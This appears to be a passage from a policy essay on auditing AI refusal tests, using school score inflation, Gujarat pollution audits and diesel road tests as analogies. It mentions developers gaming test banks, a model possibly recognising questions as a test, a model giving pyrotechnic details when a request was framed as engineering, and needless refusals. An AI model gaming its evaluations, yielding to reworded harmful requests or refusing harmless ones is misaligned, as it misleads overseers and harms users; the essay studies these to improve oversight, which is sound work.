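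Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried this with New York State's mathematics tests. Inflation there was already well known. Over three years, average eighth-grade scores on the state test had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores rose over a four-year period spanning them. The researchers ran three trials:

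- They added six audit questions to a trial version of the test, which did not count.
- They added up to four audit questions to each version of the real test.
- They used questions on parts of the curriculum that the state had only just begun to test.

In many of the comparisons, the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was related to poverty in the school and to whether pupils had scored just below the pass mark the year before, as earlier research on test preparation would predict. Several comparisons showed no such relationship, which is unsurprising with so few audit questions per pupil. The method can detect score inflation across a state, but these trials do not show that it could be used to judge a single school fairly.

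Chatbots should be easier to audit, because an assessor can ask them hundreds of extra questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar check in its jailbreak tests. Other AI models wrote the hostile prompts, and half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A model that had learned to resist only the familiar attacker would do worse on that half.

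In a refusal test, an assessor could draw 250 questions from the should-refuse bank and write 50 new ones. Suppose the model refuses 243 of the old questions and 42 of the new ones. Its total of 285 out of 300 is just enough to pass, but it refused 97 percent of the old questions and only 84 percent of the new ones. With samples of this size, the true gap probably lies between 3 and 24 points, so the assessor would want to test more new questions before accusing anyone of gaming the test.

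The new questions might also be harder. To check, the assessor could test several models on both sets, choosing models whose developers had never seen the bank. If those models refused both sets equally often, familiarity would be the most likely explanation for the gap.

The monthly updates in the Chinese standard could supply audit questions with almost no extra work if developers tested each new batch of questions before training on it and reported that result separately. The standard currently requires neither.

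### Choosing and paying the tester

An examiner who depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit each year, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that an audit could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). That was less than it cost to take the required measurements, so some auditors were probably making them up.

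The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced.
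4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. The researchers also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
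|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the particle limit, but the rechecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

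The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. More accurate reports presumably led to these cuts because the regulator already punished serious violations, sometimes by having a factory's electricity or water cut off.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. The gap between 39 and 14 percent shows that some false reporting survived.

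Examiners can be too generous even when nobody pays them for it. Local markers graded New York's high school exit exams and raised the scores of about 40 percent of the pupils who had fallen just short of passing, according to Stanford Graduate School of Education. In history, pupils were 14 times as likely to score 65, the pass mark, as 64. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* found that later reforms ended the practice. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but made the pupil less likely to take advanced courses.

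The person marking a refusal test has similar freedom, since they can count a deflection as a refusal or an answer. In China, developers that mark their own tests have a reason to mark generously, and so would an outside firm that they chose and paid. The officials' separate test works somewhat like the rechecks in Gujarat, but the standard does not require anyone to re-mark the developer's results.

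A regulator could assign testing laboratories at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second laboratory re-mark a fifth of the replies. The audit fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the market price, which matters to a small textile factory. But a refusal test has only about 600 replies, so even marking them all twice would cost very little compared with training a model.

### Testing in real use

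After the diesel scandal, Europe began testing new cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. From September 2017, new models had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways while portable equipment measured the exhaust. Traffic, hills and weather make each drive different, so engineers can no longer tune an engine to a known test schedule.

Before the change, some diesel cars emitted several times the nitrogen oxide limit on European roads. The new rules at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel, and later 1.43 times, or 114 milligrams. Diesels approved under the road test have generally emitted much less than the previous generation. Engineers can still exploit the test, because it excludes extreme temperatures, high mountains and very aggressive driving.

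Europe monitors fuel use more directly, through meters built into new cars. Older cars had no such meters, so we can't make an exact comparison with earlier years, but the first readings showed a larger gap between official and real-world fuel use than researchers had estimated. The meters make it much harder for a gap to grow for years without the regulator noticing, though they don't save fuel themselves.

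The equivalent for a chatbot would be to sample real conversations. OpenAI already builds safety tests from difficult conversations that users have had with its models, but it warns that the error rates do not represent average use, because it chose cases that its existing models handled badly. An assessor would need a random sample to learn how often a service fails.

That sample might have to be very large. If a model should refuse one prompt in 1,000, an assessor would need about 300,000 random prompts to find 300 that it should refuse. Needless refusals are easier to study, because the assessor could take 1,000 of the service's refusals and count how many of the requests were harmless.

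Either method requires a person or a program to read what users wrote. A fuel meter can record litres and kilometres without revealing where the driver went. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing their names may not hide who they are. Sampling refusals would also single out people who had asked about forbidden subjects. In China, giving those conversations to the authorities could put users at risk and discourage others from asking.

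A less intrusive method would have the company classify the conversations on its own computers and give the regulator only totals. The regulator could check the classifier by feeding it invented conversations. But the company would again control the measurement, and a classifier's failure to detect deflections would affect every conversation.

Assessors can also avoid using users' private conversations by opening ordinary accounts and posing as users themselves. A dishonest developer could program its service to recognise the accounts it gives Chinese officials, but could not easily do this with ordinary accounts. The model might still recognise the questions as a test. The Chinese standard calls for a new assessment after important updates, but not for routine checks of refusals in live use.

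### Grading results and weighting failures

A single pass mark gives people a strong reason to inflate results just below it. New York's markers could change a pupil's future by turning a 64 into a 65, but had much less reason to turn a 74 into a 75. If a regulator used several grades or a continuous score, a developer would gain less from one false refusal than it could near a single pass mark. The developer would also have a reason to keep improving a model that already refused 98 percent of harmful requests.

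The regulator still needs a cut-off to decide whether a service can launch. But it could set a lower one and use the score to determine other consequences, such as how often it retests the service. If every extra point is rewarded, providers also benefit from points they gain by gaming the test, so a graded score works best with questions that are hard to predict.

A refusal rate also counts all failures equally, a weakness that weighting them by severity would correct. The table compares two imaginary models on 300 should-refuse questions, using invented weights.

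| Harm from the answer | Weight | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| High | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Refusal rate | | 94% | 97% |
| Harm score | | 12 | 87 |

Model A fails the 95 percent pass mark and Model B passes, although Model B's answers are far more dangerous. A harm score would reverse the result. But assessors find it harder to agree on harm than on refusals, as the audit of harmful compliance showed earlier. The regulator would also have to defend the score's weights, and a developer would dispute them whenever the weights decided the result.

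The Chinese standard has no such weights and sets no separate minimum refusal rate for any risk. Its two-sided limit is still worth keeping in a graded system, because a harm score alone would not count needless refusals.

Developers can also train directly towards a two-sided limit. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes training a model to be as helpful as possible while requiring a high probability of refusal on unsafe prompts and a low one on every safe prompt. The limit on needless refusals applies to each safe prompt rather than to an average, so good results on easy questions cannot make up for bad ones elsewhere. But the paper's check identifies refusals only by set opening phrases, so it would miss a model that changed the subject on safe prompts.

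### Scoring the whole answer

A regulator could also judge whether each reply is safe and useful instead of counting refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a similar change in how OpenAI trains models. Its example is a question about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse harmful requests, gave full technical details when the question read like an engineering problem. It refused a blunter request for the same information.

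The new method, called safe-completion training, has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, other models score its replies for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

The scores in this table are invented.

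| Reply to a risky question | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An apology and nothing else | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A useful overview with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A bare apology scores low, so training rewards the model for offering something safe and useful. Serious violations lower the score more than borderline ones. On the pyrotechnic question, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, declined to give the technical details. It pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

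OpenAI compared the two kinds of training in an experiment where only the safety training differed, and in two released models. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Experiment: refusal training | Experiment: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

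GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less dangerous than o3's. On questions related to biological weapons, automatic graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the two models differ in many other ways. In the controlled experiment, the new method did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illicit acts, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

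Current models appear to do this less well in an outside test. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. For example, a user might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, first in order to store them safely, then without giving a reason, and finally in order to make a flatmate ill. A model passes a set only if all three replies are safe, which makes it harder to pass by reacting to the subject alone.

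The 20 models often failed on the ambiguous versions. When they gave a general answer without detailed instructions, the AI grader judged it unsafe 58 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for direct answers. The models may have reserved general answers for the riskiest questions, which would raise the 58 percent figure. When they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, the grader judged only 19 percent of the replies unsafe.

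The safety of replies also depended on how a question was worded. When Uppaal and colleagues asked each ambiguous question in five different ways, the models gave safe replies to all five versions only 53 percent of the time on average. The exact rates are uncertain because one AI model graded all the replies and the prompts were artificial. Still, a regulator that scored whole answers would need to test several wordings of each question, and could not assume that a vague answer is safe.

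OpenAI continued with this approach in its September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations, where the main measure is the share of replies and actions that its safety policies allow. It separately checks whether the model refuses harmless requests or adds needless or judgemental warnings. It also runs the difficult conversations without outside filters, so a blocklist cannot improve the result. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by other researchers, does not change which requests a model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

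China's refusal test could penalise a model trained for safe completion. If someone asks for an article on why people from one province make bad tenants, the model might explain why the claim is unfair and offer to write about how landlords can check references. A strict checker could count that as an answer rather than a refusal, and 16 such replies out of 300 would fail the model. The reply would pass the separate content test, but so would a bare apology. The standard would need a measure of helpfulness to reward the better reply, and examiners would have to agree on what helps the person asking.
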